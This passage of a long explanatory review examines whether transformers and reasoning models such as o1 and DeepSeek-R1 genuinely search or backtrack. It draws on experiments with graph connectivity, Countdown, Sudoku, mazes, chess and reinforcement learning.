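The method became harder to learn as graphs grew, and for a model of fixed size, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero. Larger models were not consistently better at reaching the solution on graphs of up to 31 points.

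Saparov and colleagues then tested written search. They gave a model the graph and a correct record of a depth-first search so far, and trained it to name the next point the search would visit, including after a dead end. Three layers were enough for this, since the model could read from the record some of what it had previously needed layers to compute. But the models still struggled as graphs grew. Extra parameters reduced the number of examples needed but not the total computation. The test was also easier than real use, where a model has to continue from a record it wrote itself, including any mistakes.

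Saparov and colleagues conclude that transformers will not solve the task with standard training. That is a large extrapolation from very small networks, and they leave open that much larger models, or a curriculum that starts with easy cases, could succeed. Later work also suggests that the training data is part of the problem. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, show that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can handle graphs in which the shortest route between any two connected points is at most 3^*L* links, or 27 links for three layers. Training on graphs within that limit pushes the model towards the correct algorithm, while training on graphs beyond it pushes the model towards a crude rule based on how many links each point has. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs beyond the limit from the training data,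 standard transformers also learned the exact algorithm.

The shape of the graph also affects performance. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids but poor generalisation on graphs made of separate chains.

A model is even more likely to learn shortcuts when it can see a long trace. Yang, Li and colleagues, who proved that a transformer can recover the stack, also explain why it may not learn to. Suppose the result of some inner step equals the final answer in every training example. A model that sees the whole trace can learn to copy that result, which is simpler than learning the rule and fits the training data equally well. It then fails on examples where the two differ. A recursive model cannot make this mistake, because the inner result is not in its context.

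Yang and colleagues saw a failure of this general kind when they compared recursive models with chains of thought on Go, using a 4 × 4 board. An exact solver decided whether the player to move could force a win, and wrote out its search. These traces contain lookahead in the full sense, including *value backup*, in which verdicts on later positions pass back up the tree to determine the verdict on the first. Transformers with about 3 million parameters learned to reproduce the traces:

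| Result on 4 × 4 Go | Chain of thought | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace matches, searches like those in training | 73.4% | 91.8% |
| Whole trace matches, searches longer than in training | 1.0% | 38.5% |
| Final verdict correct | 96.9% | 99.2% |
| Final verdict correct and trace is a valid proof | 81.6% | 96.9% |

The last two rows cover positions like those in training. In about 15% of them, the chain-of-thought model gave the right verdict after a search that did not establish it. A correct answer at the end of a search-like trace is therefore weak evidence that the search was sound, even for a model trained only on sound searches.

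### A searcher that skips branches

Lu and colleagues use a simple formula to argue that unsystematic search must fail on large problems. They imagine a depth-first search of a binary tree of depth *d*, with *m* solutions among its leaves. At each decision, the searcher has a probability *q* of not overlooking a branch.

To reach one particular solution, the searcher must keep the right branch at every decision on the way. The formula counts *d* − 1 decisions, so the probability of reaching that solution is *q*^(*d*−1), and the probability of missing it is 1 − *q*^(*d*−1). If the searcher misses each solution independently, it misses all *m* with probability (1 − *q*^(*d*−1))^*m*. The probability of finding at least one is therefore

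*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*^(*d*−1))^*m*

For a searcher that keeps the right branch 95% of the time, this gives:

| Depth | One solution | Five solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 99% |
| 20 | 38% | 91% |
| 30 | 23% | 72% |
| 50 | 8% | 34% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3% |

The column for five solutions shows Lu and colleagues' main point. The searcher succeeds more than 99.5% of the time up to depth 9, so it would be hard to tell from a perfect one on a benchmark of shallow problems with several solutions, but the same flaw ruins its performance at depth 50.

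The numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. Lu and colleagues define the error as omitting "one of the two child nodes". If either child is equally likely to be omitted, a 5% error rate removes the branch leading to a given solution only 2.5% of the time. The formula makes sense only if *q* is the chance of keeping a branch that leads to a solution, rather than the chance of making no omission. With *q* at 0.975, success at depth 50 with five solutions rises from 34% to 82%.

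Independence cannot hold exactly either, because the first decision in a binary tree has only two branches. At least three of any five solutions lie behind the same branch, and skipping that branch loses those solutions together. Solutions to real problems often cluster much more tightly. If all five share the first 40 of the 49 decisions and nothing after that, the probability of success at depth 50 is 0.95⁴⁰ × 0.993, or about 13%.

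Allowing the searcher to return to a skipped branch has the opposite effect. Three independent attempts at the whole tree would raise 34% to about 72%. A reasoning model can make further attempts within one trace, but they may not be independent. If it skipped a branch because it rarely generates that kind of move, it will probably skip it again.

The assumption about resources is the least realistic. Lu and colleagues give the searcher more than *d* × 2^*d* moves, so it never runs out of time. That is about 10,000 moves at depth 10, which a long trace might just accommodate, but about 56 quadrillion at depth 50, which no searcher could finish. Solving such a problem requires deliberately skipping nearly all of the tree, and the search succeeds if the evaluator skips the right parts. The formula treats every skipped branch as an oversight and keeps *q* the same at all depths. A good evaluator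 would raise *q* for the branches that matter. If a model loses track of its state as the trace grows, *q* would fall with depth, making the decline steeper than the formula predicts.

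## Models trained on the traces of search algorithms

When a search program generates a model's training traces, every state in them is correct and every return to an earlier state has a known cause. Researchers can then check the model's own traces line by line, which is nearly impossible with the loose prose of a reasoning model. They can also test whether the model searches better than the program it learned from, and whether its answers depend on the search. The SAT and Go models described above were trained this way, and similar experiments on puzzles, mazes and board games have tested these questions more directly.

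### How the traces record a search

Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 four-number Countdown problems and recorded how one of 12 programs, two depth-first and ten breadth-first, searched for a solution to each. The programs skipped branches that a simple formula rated as unpromising, so only 57% of the searches reached the target. The traces have the same labelled lines as the earlier example of making 10 from 2, 3 and 5 in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*. They leave out the formula's scores, so a model trained on them has to learn which states to skip without that information.

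In one of Gandhi and colleagues' examples, the task is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. The search makes five first moves and expands each into five further states before it subtracts 12 from 30 to get 18, although 30 and 12 was the first pair it wrote down. Gandhi and colleagues kept such detours in the training data because they wanted the model to see mistakes and recoveries as well as solutions.

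In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained models on traces of A* search solving mazes and Sokoban puzzles. A* always expands the state with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. Each line of the trace either creates a state, adding it to the frontier, or closes it, removing it for expansion. In a maze, "create 0 1 c1 c2" means the square at (0, 1) is one step from the start and an estimated two steps from the goal. After the trace, the model writes its plan as a separate list of squares.

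Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on chess and other board games, then taught it to write a search tree in a single response. The prompt sets the tree's depth and breadth. The model lists the most promising moves with an estimated chance of winning for each, writes out the position each one leads to, evaluates the replies, and passes the results back to the first move. This is minimax search, which assumes that both sides play their best moves. The traces meet every requirement of the lookahead criterion, including value backup.

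The model's written search trees were accurate. On 5,980 positions from real games, it produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time. Even before the search training, it wrote the correct new position after a move in at least 99.6% of tests, including on random boards unlike anything in normal play.

### Whether the models outdo their teachers

Gandhi and colleagues trained a 250-million-parameter model on search traces, and it solved 51% of new Countdown problems. A model trained only on correct solutions solved 26%, although its training data contained 500,000 solutions and the search model's only 285,000. Each model got one attempt, but a successful search trace visited 75 states on average, so the search model had many more chances to hit the target.

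The model still did slightly worse than the average of the 12 search programs whose traces it was trained on. Unlike the programs, it had to do its own arithmetic, and it made about two errors per trace. The states it visited had an overlap score of 0.57 with those of the most similar program, where 1 would mean the same states, so it was not simply copying one program.

Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model further on its own output. With STaR, they had the model generate 100,000 correct traces, trained it on them, and repeated this three times. With APA, a reinforcement learning method, they rewarded traces that were correct and short.

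| Model | Problems solved | States visited when correct | Arithmetic errors per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original search model | 51.3% | 75 | 2.2 |
| After STaR | 55.6% | 66 | 1.9 |
| After APA | 56.5% | 65 | 0.7 |

The improved models solved about 4% of a set of 10,000 problems that all 12 programs had failed to solve. They also solved about 36% of the problems whose recorded search had failed, though another of the 12 programs might have solved those. The 12 programs all skip branches, and a program that checked every route would have solved all of these problems, because every problem in the training set has a solution.

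Lehnert and colleagues trained a model on traces of A* search, then taught it to solve Sokoban puzzles with shorter traces. For each training puzzle, the model generated 32 traces. The researchers kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan, provided it was shorter than the original, and trained the model on the new set. After three rounds, the model's traces were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A* on the puzzles it solved optimally. It found an optimal plan for 93.7% of 200 new puzzles, up from 90.8% before the three rounds. A model of the same size trained only on plans found optimal plans for 86.8%, and one 17 times larger did so for 92.2%.

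A* with this heuristic always finds an optimal plan, while the model's shorter searches sometimes fail. Traces were selected only by their length and final plan, so one that skipped steps a real search would need could be selected as easily as one that searched in a better order.

In chess, the model was trained on estimates of winning chances from the engine Stockfish. At full strength, Stockfish outperformed every version of the model in Schultz and colleagues' main comparison, but the model played better as its written search grew, up to four alternatives per position and two moves deep. In one position, it initially rated a move to d6 highest. After exploring its three best candidates one move further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. A working search should produce this kind of switch, but a longer trace also gives the model more computation, so the rise in strength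 alone doesn't prove that the backed-up values were responsible.

Schultz and colleagues also had an outside program run the search, using the same model to supply moves and evaluations. This raised the model's estimated chess rating from 2,923 to 2,988 with 100 simulated lines of play and to 3,209 with 2,000. A search of that size is too long to write out in a single response.

### Backtracking and parallel sampling at equal cost

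A long search trace uses far more computation than a short answer, so a fair comparison would give the model without search the same total amount of computation for extra attempts. Tian Qin and colleagues made this comparison in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. For each of two games, they trained a backtracking model on complete depth-first search traces and a direct model on the same solutions with the dead ends removed.

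The Countdown models had 17 million parameters. Each game had 1,152 possible routes. Depth-first search with pruning solved 57% of the 500,000 training games, and the direct model trained on only those 285,000 solutions. The Sudoku models had 38 million parameters and trained on 2.8 million puzzles, most of them hard, with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. A solver applied seven standard rules of deduction, guessed when none applied, and solved 98% of the puzzles.

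The Sudoku traces mark each guess and each reversal. In one example, the solver makes three guesses in succession, then finds a cell with no possible digit left. It reverses the third guess, tries the only other digit for that cell, and fails again. So it goes back to the second guess, changes it from 3 to 9, and fills the rest of the board by deduction.

Qin and colleagues measured compute in arithmetic operations, including those for attention, which needs more operations per token as the text gets longer. By their formula, one 4,096-token trace from the Countdown model takes as much compute as about eleven 512-token answers, although it is only eight times as long as one of them. They tested 200 new problems per game. The backtracking model could write up to 4,096 tokens, while the direct model generated many independent solutions and solved a problem if any of them was right.

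With equal computation, the direct model did better on Countdown and the backtracking model did better on Sudoku. On both games, the direct model's accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of computation, while the backtracking model gained less and less from longer traces. Qin and colleagues suggest that the backtracking model loses track of the states it has visited as the trace grows.

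The scoring suits puzzles because a few lines of code can check an answer. When Qin and colleagues instead scored the direct model on its most frequent Countdown solution, accuracy was close to that of a single attempt, partly because different correct solutions split the vote. The result still means that the direct model's win depends on having a checker.

### Why the Countdown model wasted its search

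The backtracking model learned the depth-first program's search order as well as its method. Qin and colleagues counted the dead ends the model reached before each solution, and the counts correlated with the program's. Within any given number of dead ends, the two also solved similar sets of problems. The direct model solved a very different set and needed fewer than ten attempts for most problems. It had never seen the program's search order, so it could learn which moves tend to work.

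On Countdown, the direct model improved steadily between 3 million and 144 million parameters, while the backtracking model did not improve and stayed close to the success rate of the traces it was trained on. On Sudoku, where the traces nearly always ended in a solution, both kinds of model improved with size.

Qin and colleagues tried two remedies. Training on a mixture of 32 depth-first and breadth-first strategies raised accuracy almost to the limit set by the new traces, but still not above the direct model. They also shortened the depth-first traces by leaving out the last step of each search line, so that the model had to work out whether the remaining numbers could reach the target. This worked better, and the backtracking model roughly matched the direct one.

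At the full 4,096 tokens, the model trained on shortened traces solved 124 of the 200 problems and the original solved 102. The new model solved 41 problems the original had not, but failed on 19 the original had solved. These counts come from a table by Qin and colleagues, who nevertheless describe the larger set of solved problems as containing the smaller. The improvement suggests that part of the written search was unnecessary because the model could look one step ahead without writing. A complete record of a search may therefore be a worse training text than one that omits the easy steps.

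### When returning to an earlier state pays

Countdown takes three moves, while a hard Sudoku has some 50 to 60 cells to fill. Qin and colleagues suspected that this difference in depth explained the opposite results, and changed both games to test the idea. In a stacked version of Countdown, the player uses four numbers to reach a fifth, then combines it with three more to reach the final target. This doubles the depth while avoiding the large increase in possible routes that more numbers would bring in the ordinary game, where five numbers already allow 46,080. The direct model's lead shrank, and at some budgets the backtracking model overtook it. On easier Sudoku boards, with about 30 cells filled in, the backtracking model's lead shrank for models with 38 million parameters, but the result was unclear at 17 million.

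Depth matters because an independent attempt starts over and has to get every move right, whereas a model that backtracks can keep its correct moves if it can recognize the wrong ones. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studied that ability in transformers with 1 to 16 million parameters, trained on multiplication and Sudoku. The model proposes a step, marks it as correct or incorrect, and tries again from the same state if it rejects the step.

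Suppose a proposed step is right with probability *μ*, and the model wrongly rejects a right step with probability *r* and wrongly accepts a wrong one with probability *w*. It keeps trying until it accepts something, so the step it finally accepts is right with probability

*μ*(1 − *r*) / [*μ*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *μ*)*w*]

This is greater than *μ* whenever *r* + *w* is less than 1, which only requires checking to be better than chance. Suppose a model proposes the right step 80% of the time, rejects 10% of right steps and accepts 30% of wrong ones. On each try it accepts a right step 72% of the time and a wrong one 6% of the time, so 92% of the steps it accepts are right. Over ten steps, its chance of getting every step right rises from 11% without checking to 45% with it.

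Once the model has accepted a wrong step, retrying doesn't help, because every continuation from there fails. Yu and colleagues therefore added a rule that returns to the previous state after a set number of rejections. They proved that the rule helps on long problems only if the model rejects steps more often from an incorrect state than from a correct one, and only if the rule allows enough attempts at each state. In the example above, the model rejects 22% of the steps it tries from a correct state, so it would have to reject more than 22% from an incorrect state for the rule to help.

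In the experiments, returning to earlier states beat simple retrying on Sudoku but not on multiplication. Besides depth, a second reason Sudoku favours backtracking is that mistakes can be easier to detect, for example when two identical digits appear in the same row. In multiplication, a wrong intermediate sum looks like any other number, so the model could detect the error only by repeating the earlier calculation.

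In Yu and colleagues' system, however, a fixed procedure outside the model decides when to retry or go back and gives the model only the current state. This makes the system closer to Tree of Thoughts than to a search written in one stream.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Qin and colleagues trained both Countdown models further with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model generates a group of answers, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The problems were the same as before, so any improvement had to come from how the model used its attempts.

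With 4,096 tokens, the backtracking model's accuracy rose from 51% to nearly 70%, well above the 57% of the program that had written its traces. The problems it solved at a given number of mistakes also overlapped less than before with those solved by depth-first search, so it had learned to search differently. Its accuracy was still only about level with what the direct model had achieved by parallel sampling before any reinforcement learning.

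After reinforcement learning, the direct model solved just over 40% of problems at the first attempt, but it had already been able to solve all of these within 64 attempts. Its answers also became so alike that extra attempts added little. The training made this model more consistent, whereas the backtracking model also gained from longer traces.

Models sometimes got better at search without getting better at checking their steps. GRPO made Yu and colleagues' multiplication models less likely to reject correct steps but more likely to accept wrong ones. Accuracy improved on problems of familiar size and hardly changed on larger ones. A model that rejects fewer steps finishes sooner, which helps when training limits the number of steps, even if the model is no better at spotting errors.

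Yu and colleagues also found that some of their smaller models became better at multiplication after learning to check steps, even when the researchers turned checking off during the test. They suggest that learning to recognise errors improved what the models had learned about the steps. Training on search-like material can therefore raise accuracy even when the model does not search while answering.

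### Right answers after the wrong search

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether the content of a search trace matters. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 × 30 squares, with A* traces in much the same format as Lehnert and colleagues'. A program replayed each trace a model wrote and rejected it if, for example, the model entered a wall, closed a square that was not on the frontier, or wrote a plan that differed from the one its search had found.

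Models trained on correct traces sometimes reached a correct plan after an invalid trace. This was true of 2.3% of correct plans on mazes without loops and 18.9% on mazes with randomly placed walls. It became more common on problems that needed longer searches than those in training. A model trained on 50,000 traces of up to 3,500 tokens solved only 16% of the hardest test mazes, and 48% of its correct plans on those mazes followed an invalid trace.

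These figures are less damaging to the idea of written search than they may seem. One error anywhere in a trace of several thousand tokens makes the whole trace invalid, and a person who makes one slip in a long search and still finds the way has still searched. The other main experiment is harder to explain away. Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the training data so that each maze came with its own correct plan but with the A* trace of an unrelated maze. The percentages are correct plans on new mazes:

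| Training mazes and traces | Mazes without loops | Random walls | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops, no trace | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Without loops, correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Without loops, shuffled traces | 83.3% | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8% | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random walls, shuffled traces | 45.8% | 89.1% | 95.4% |

Models trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they performed as well as the other models or much better. Their traces had the form of an A* search, with costs and estimates for each square, but described a search of some other maze. These traces fail the condition that the states be real, so they cannot have determined the plan the way a search does.

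Better performance after training on traces is not by itself evidence of search, because shuffled traces produce the same kind of advantage. This undermines a conclusion that Lehnert and colleagues drew from earlier maze experiments. They found that models trained with traces beat models trained on plans alone, and concluded that the traces help by letting the model carry out the computation step by step. Valmeekam and colleagues report that Lehnert and colleagues' original model also gives correct plans after invalid traces. It is still unexplained why irrelevant traces help. The extra tokens may give the model room to compute the plan internally, or writing about mazes in general may teach it how squares connect.

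The experiment does not show that models trained on correct traces ignore them. Shuffled traces contain no information about the maze being solved, so a model trained on them has to learn to solve mazes without using them, while a model trained on reliable traces does not. One of Valmeekam and colleagues' results suggests that the two models may work differently. When they shuffled only some of the traces in a smaller training set, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the shuffled share approached 100%. They conclude that consistent traces matter more than correct ones. But accuracy would also fall at first if the model had been using the correct traces and could no longer rely on them.

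On the mazes with random walls, reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct plans that followed a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. On mazes without loops, trace validity stayed at about 97% to 98%. In Countdown, by contrast, Gandhi and colleagues' reinforcement learning cut arithmetic errors by more than two thirds.

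The difference probably comes from where the answer appears. In a Countdown trace, the moves that reach the target are the answer. A trace about other numbers would score zero, and rewarding a correct answer also rewards correct arithmetic, at least along the successful branch. In a maze, the model writes the plan separately after the trace, so it can earn the reward however bad the trace is. The reward constrains the failed branches of a Countdown trace less than the successful one, because a model could write irrelevant dead ends and then a correct solution.

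Trace length also did not reliably indicate how much search an unfamiliar problem needed. On the kind of maze it had trained on, the loop-free model wrote longer traces for mazes that took A* longer, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On mazes with random walls, the correlation was only 0.02.

These results come from small models that learned one task from scratch by imitating a program. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, an existing language model, and report largely similar results, but they caution that its earlier training is unknown. *Position* (2025) argues more generally against treating such intermediate text as a record of thinking. Large reasoning models also have knowledge from other text, which might let them answer without the trace, but they face problems too long to solve without writing anything down. Most of them never trained on the output of a search program,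 so their backtracking must have another source.

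## Where the backtracking of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 comes from

OpenAI released an early version of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Both companies credit reinforcement learning with teaching their models to notice mistakes and try something else. If training favoured this behaviour because it solved problems, that is some reason to think the models search, but if they copied it from human writing or other models' traces, the wording may be just a habit. DeepSeek has published far more about its training than OpenAI, so most of the evidence concerns R1 and open models like it.

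### A reward for the answer alone

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how DeepSeek first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero. They applied reinforcement learning with GRPO to DeepSeek-V3 Base, a *base model* (one that has only learned to continue text), without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. A short template told the model to write its reasoning and then its answer. A program rewarded correct answers, which it checked by, for example, comparing them with a known result or running code against tests. It gave a further reward for following the template. The content of the reasoning had no effect on the reward.

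The model wrote 16 responses to each question. GRPO, which reinforces those that score above the group's average, weighted each one according to its reward *r*:

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose all 16 responses follow the template and four are correct. Each correct response then has an *A* of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If six responses contain "wait" followed by a second attempt, and three of those six are correct, the *A* values of the six add up to about 3.5 and those of the other ten to about −3.5. Training therefore makes "wait" more common, even though the reward doesn't depend on the word. The same would happen if "wait" appeared alongside correct answers without helping to produce them, because *A* is the same for every part of a response, whether or not that part helped.

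Traces get longer for a similar reason, since extra tokens carry no penalty until the trace reaches the maximum length. For example, a model might solve 40% of problems at the first attempt, recognise half of its failures and never abandon a correct answer. If it retries those recognised failures once, with the same chance of success, it solves 52%.

R1-Zero's average single-response score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, and its responses grew steadily longer. Score and length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens. At one point in training, the model began to write "wait" much more often, which Guo and colleagues call an "aha moment".

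The DeepSeek-R1 paper's example is the equation √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*. The model squares it twice, gets a fourth-degree equation in *x*, writes that it has had an aha moment and goes back to the start. It then squares the original equation once and considers squaring it a second time, as before. The model could continue differently, because the equation is only quadratic in *a*, but the published extract ends before it does so. The extract shows the model returning to an earlier state, but not that the first attempt changed what it did next.

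### No tree in R1, and few details about o1

R1 writes its response as a single stream, with no controller to store branches or choose between them. Guo and colleagues contrast this with majority voting and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the search method used by the Go program AlphaGo. MCTS builds a tree by repeatedly following promising moves to a new state, estimating how good that state is, and updating the estimates for the moves that led there. It gives rarely tried moves a bonus so that it keeps exploring.

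DeepSeek tried MCTS during development and lists it among its unsuccessful attempts in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the report. The researchers split answers into steps, used a value model to guide the search, and trained on the answers the search found. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, so they limited how far each state could expand, and the search then tended to get stuck in local optima. They also found it hard to train a value model good enough to keep the results improving. They accept that tree search can help a finished model while it answers, but R1 does not use it.

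The released R1 also had training that R1-Zero lacked. DeepSeek collected R1-Zero traces that reached correct answers, had people rewrite some of them in a conversational style, and used a language model to rewrite more in the same way. DeepSeek preferred traces with reflection and verification, and trained R1 on a few thousand of them before further reinforcement learning. R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to use "we" or no pronoun. *DeepSeek-R1* cautions that the model's vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

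OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says that reinforcement learning taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when the current one fails. It also reports that accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on each answer. It does not describe the reward or the training data, or say whether o1 learned from search traces. OpenAI published chains of thought for a few problems, but users see only a model-written summary of o1's reasoning.

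Some of OpenAI's results also relied on selection outside the trace. On AIME 2024, o1 scored 74% with one response per problem, 83% with the most common answer among 64 responses, and 93% when a learned scoring function selected from 1,000. The last two figures depend on sampling many responses in parallel, so only the 74% is relevant to what o1 can do in a single trace. The announcement doesn't explain how the system produces that single response.

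### The argument for search in context

In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) argue that written solutions leave out the search behind them, so a model has to search in its trace. They illustrate this with the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line rotates around one point in a finite set until it hits another, which becomes the new pivot. Contestants had to decide whether some starting line makes every point a pivot infinitely often.

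The proof is a few sentences long and starts by choosing a line that splits the points roughly in half. That choice makes little sense to a reader who doesn't already know how the line will behave. Only a handful of more than 600 contestants solved the problem. According to Xiang and colleagues, most tried standard tools that didn't help, and those who succeeded experimented with the geometry.

A textbook records a question *q*, the steps of a solution *s* and an answer *a*. Xiang and colleagues say that the real process also includes exploratory thoughts *z*, which the textbook omits:

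*q* → *z*₁ → … → *z*ₖ → (*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, *a*)

A model trained on textbook solutions has to write the first step as though someone had already explored the problem. On a hard problem, that may take more computation than the model can do before it writes the step. Xiang and colleagues call the missing exploration Meta Chain-of-Thought, and argue that a model can handle such problems if it writes the exploration down first. If so, long traces should help most on hard problems. On HARP, a set of competition mathematics problems, the o1 models' lead over most other models did grow with difficulty. The other models wrote solutions about as long as human ones.

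A model that would benefit from searching could still write long traces that do something else, so Xiang and colleagues also read traces from four reasoning models working on the same mathematics problem. For comparison, they generated synthetic traces by running MCTS and a best-first search with Gemini 1.5 Pro, an ordinary language model. They scored each partial solution by having the model complete it 128 times and counting how many completions were correct.

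| Model | What Xiang and colleagues observed |
|---|---|
| o1 | Abrupt changes of direction, frequent returns to the same points, repeated steps |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a version from 2024, before the full release) | Similar, but smoother and with much more self-evaluation |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Smoother, with fewer returns, often to the very beginning |
| QwQ, from Alibaba's Qwen team | Like Gemini, several whole solutions one after another |

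Gemini and QwQ are therefore the models that retry whole solutions instead of branching at a step. In the example, Gemini solved the problem correctly and then solved it again from scratch. Retrying this way is closer to writing out parallel samples one after another than to tree search, although a later attempt can benefit from an earlier one.

Xiang and colleagues noticed that o1's trace resembled their MCTS trace, and they suggest that o1's training data included examples of search. They do not claim that o1 runs a tree search while it answers. Even so, this is a lot to infer from one successful trace per model. Their MCTS trace also backtracked excessively, even from states with the maximum score, which they attribute to the exploration bonus. A model could repeat itself for simpler reasons, such as losing track of what it has tried. R1 also counts against the inference, because it backtracks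 even though, according to its published recipe, DeepSeek trained it on edited R1-Zero traces rather than the output of a search program.

### What was there before reinforcement learning

GRPO can only reinforce what a model already writes at least occasionally, so R1's backtracking may have begun as imitation of text in V3 Base's training data. DeepSeek says it trained V3 Base on web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding text from other models. But *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, and that the mathematics and code in the data exposed V3 Base to a large volume of reasoning traces. R1-Zero was therefore trained without worked examples only in the sense that DeepSeek added none during reinforcement learning.

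Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour that a base model shows only rarely. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that a base model reflected on its own work in about 0.6% of cases on MATH500, a set of competition problems. R1-Zero's training used 512 responses per step, so at that rate about three responses in each step would contain reflection. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave adversarial examples to partly trained OLMo-2 models. The models showed at least some ability to correct themselves in about 64% of task attempts. They seldom reflected explicitly, but did so more as pretraining went on.

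Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They counted a model as using the word if "wait" appeared at least 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens.

| Training | Models that write "wait" afterwards |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning directly on a base model that lacks the word | 1 of 18 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base model that lacks it | 13 of 14 |
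| Reinforcement learning on a model that already uses it | 9 of 9 |

The 18 runs in the first row raised accuracy on MATH-500 by a median of 42.9 percentage points. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model's mathematics this much without producing "wait". Other phrases such as "hold on" did not replace it.

In the open model OLMo-3 7B, the word stayed rare through the main stage of pretraining, then jumped to about 4 uses per 1,000 tokens after mid-training, a later stage whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning raised its frequency from about 5 to a peak of 17 uses per 1,000 tokens. DeepSeek saw a similar rise in R1-Zero, but in OLMo-3 the source of the word is known. Reinforcement learning does not always cause this increase. When Kou and colleagues applied a different version of GRPO to the same base model, the word did not become more common.

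Qwen3.5's base models, which are more recent, already write "wait" about once or twice per 1,000 tokens. As reasoning traces spread through pretraining data, it becomes harder to find a base model that could be used to show that reinforcement learning created the habit.

Kou and colleagues also tested whether models use phrases such as "wait" or "hmm" in response to errors. They gave models a series of correct steps, or the same steps with one arithmetic error, and checked whether such a phrase followed within two sentences. OLMo-3 already used these phrases before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, they distinguished errors from correct steps better, although the model also used them more often overall. This is some evidence that the model evaluates its steps, which search requires, but it doesn't show that the model then tried a better branch.

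### Four behaviours and two models

If reinforcement learning amplifies existing habits, a model with the right habits should gain more from it. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this on the puzzle Countdown in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, in the same way, rewarding them for solving the puzzle. Both started with low scores, but after training Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

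Another language model checked the responses for four behaviours: backtracking, verification (checking a result), subgoal setting (choosing an intermediate target) and backward chaining (working back from the goal, for example by looking for a number that divides the target).

Before training, Qwen showed all four behaviors much more often than Llama. During training, Qwen verified and backtracked more as its performance improved, while Llama still rarely showed any of the four. Even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B seldom backtracked.

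Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so a correlation between the two models proves little. Gandhi and colleagues therefore had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown traces containing chosen behaviours, and fine-tuned Llama on them before reinforcement learning. With this step, which they call priming, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. As controls, they primed Llama with empty reasoning, or with placeholder tokens that made the traces equally long. Llama reached only about 30–35% in both cases, so the gain did not come from extra length alone.

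Llama improved just as much after priming on traces that all ended in wrong solutions, as long as they contained the behaviours. Once a model has learned how to try, check and go back, reinforcement learning can correct its arithmetic, as it did for the *Stream of Search* models. Training strengthened two of the four behaviours, backtracking and verification, and weakened the other two, which suits a puzzle that can be solved by trial and error.

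Gandhi and colleagues then tried to produce the same effect with more ordinary text. They searched OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and found that backtracking and verification were infrequent. They selected pages containing these behaviours, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and continued pretraining Llama on the result. After reinforcement learning, this Llama model performed about as well as Qwen. A control version trained on pages with few of the behaviours improved little.

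These experiments are good evidence that a model's earlier habits affect what reinforcement learning can do with it. However, they cover only one game and small models, and every set of priming traces with real behaviours included backtracking, so they cannot show whether verification alone would have been enough. Qwen also changed its style late in training. It stopped remarking, for example, that 8 × 35 is 280 and too high, and just listed attempts until one worked. Counting verbal checks would miss that the model was still trying alternatives. The same applies to the models in which Kou and colleagues found no "wait".

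Distillation, in which one model learns from another's traces, gives a similar result on harder problems. Dacheng Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on long traces that they had deliberately corrupted. Wrong answers and altered numbers did little harm, but shuffling or deleting steps did much more. They conclude that the model learns mainly from the structure of the traces.

### Whether a copied procedure can be search

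A sceptic can use this to argue that the models are only imitating search. Human authors and earlier models wrote "wait, that's wrong" when they had found a mistake. A language model learns that such phrases appear in long solutions and are usually followed by a new attempt. It can then reproduce this sequence whether or not it has found a mistake.

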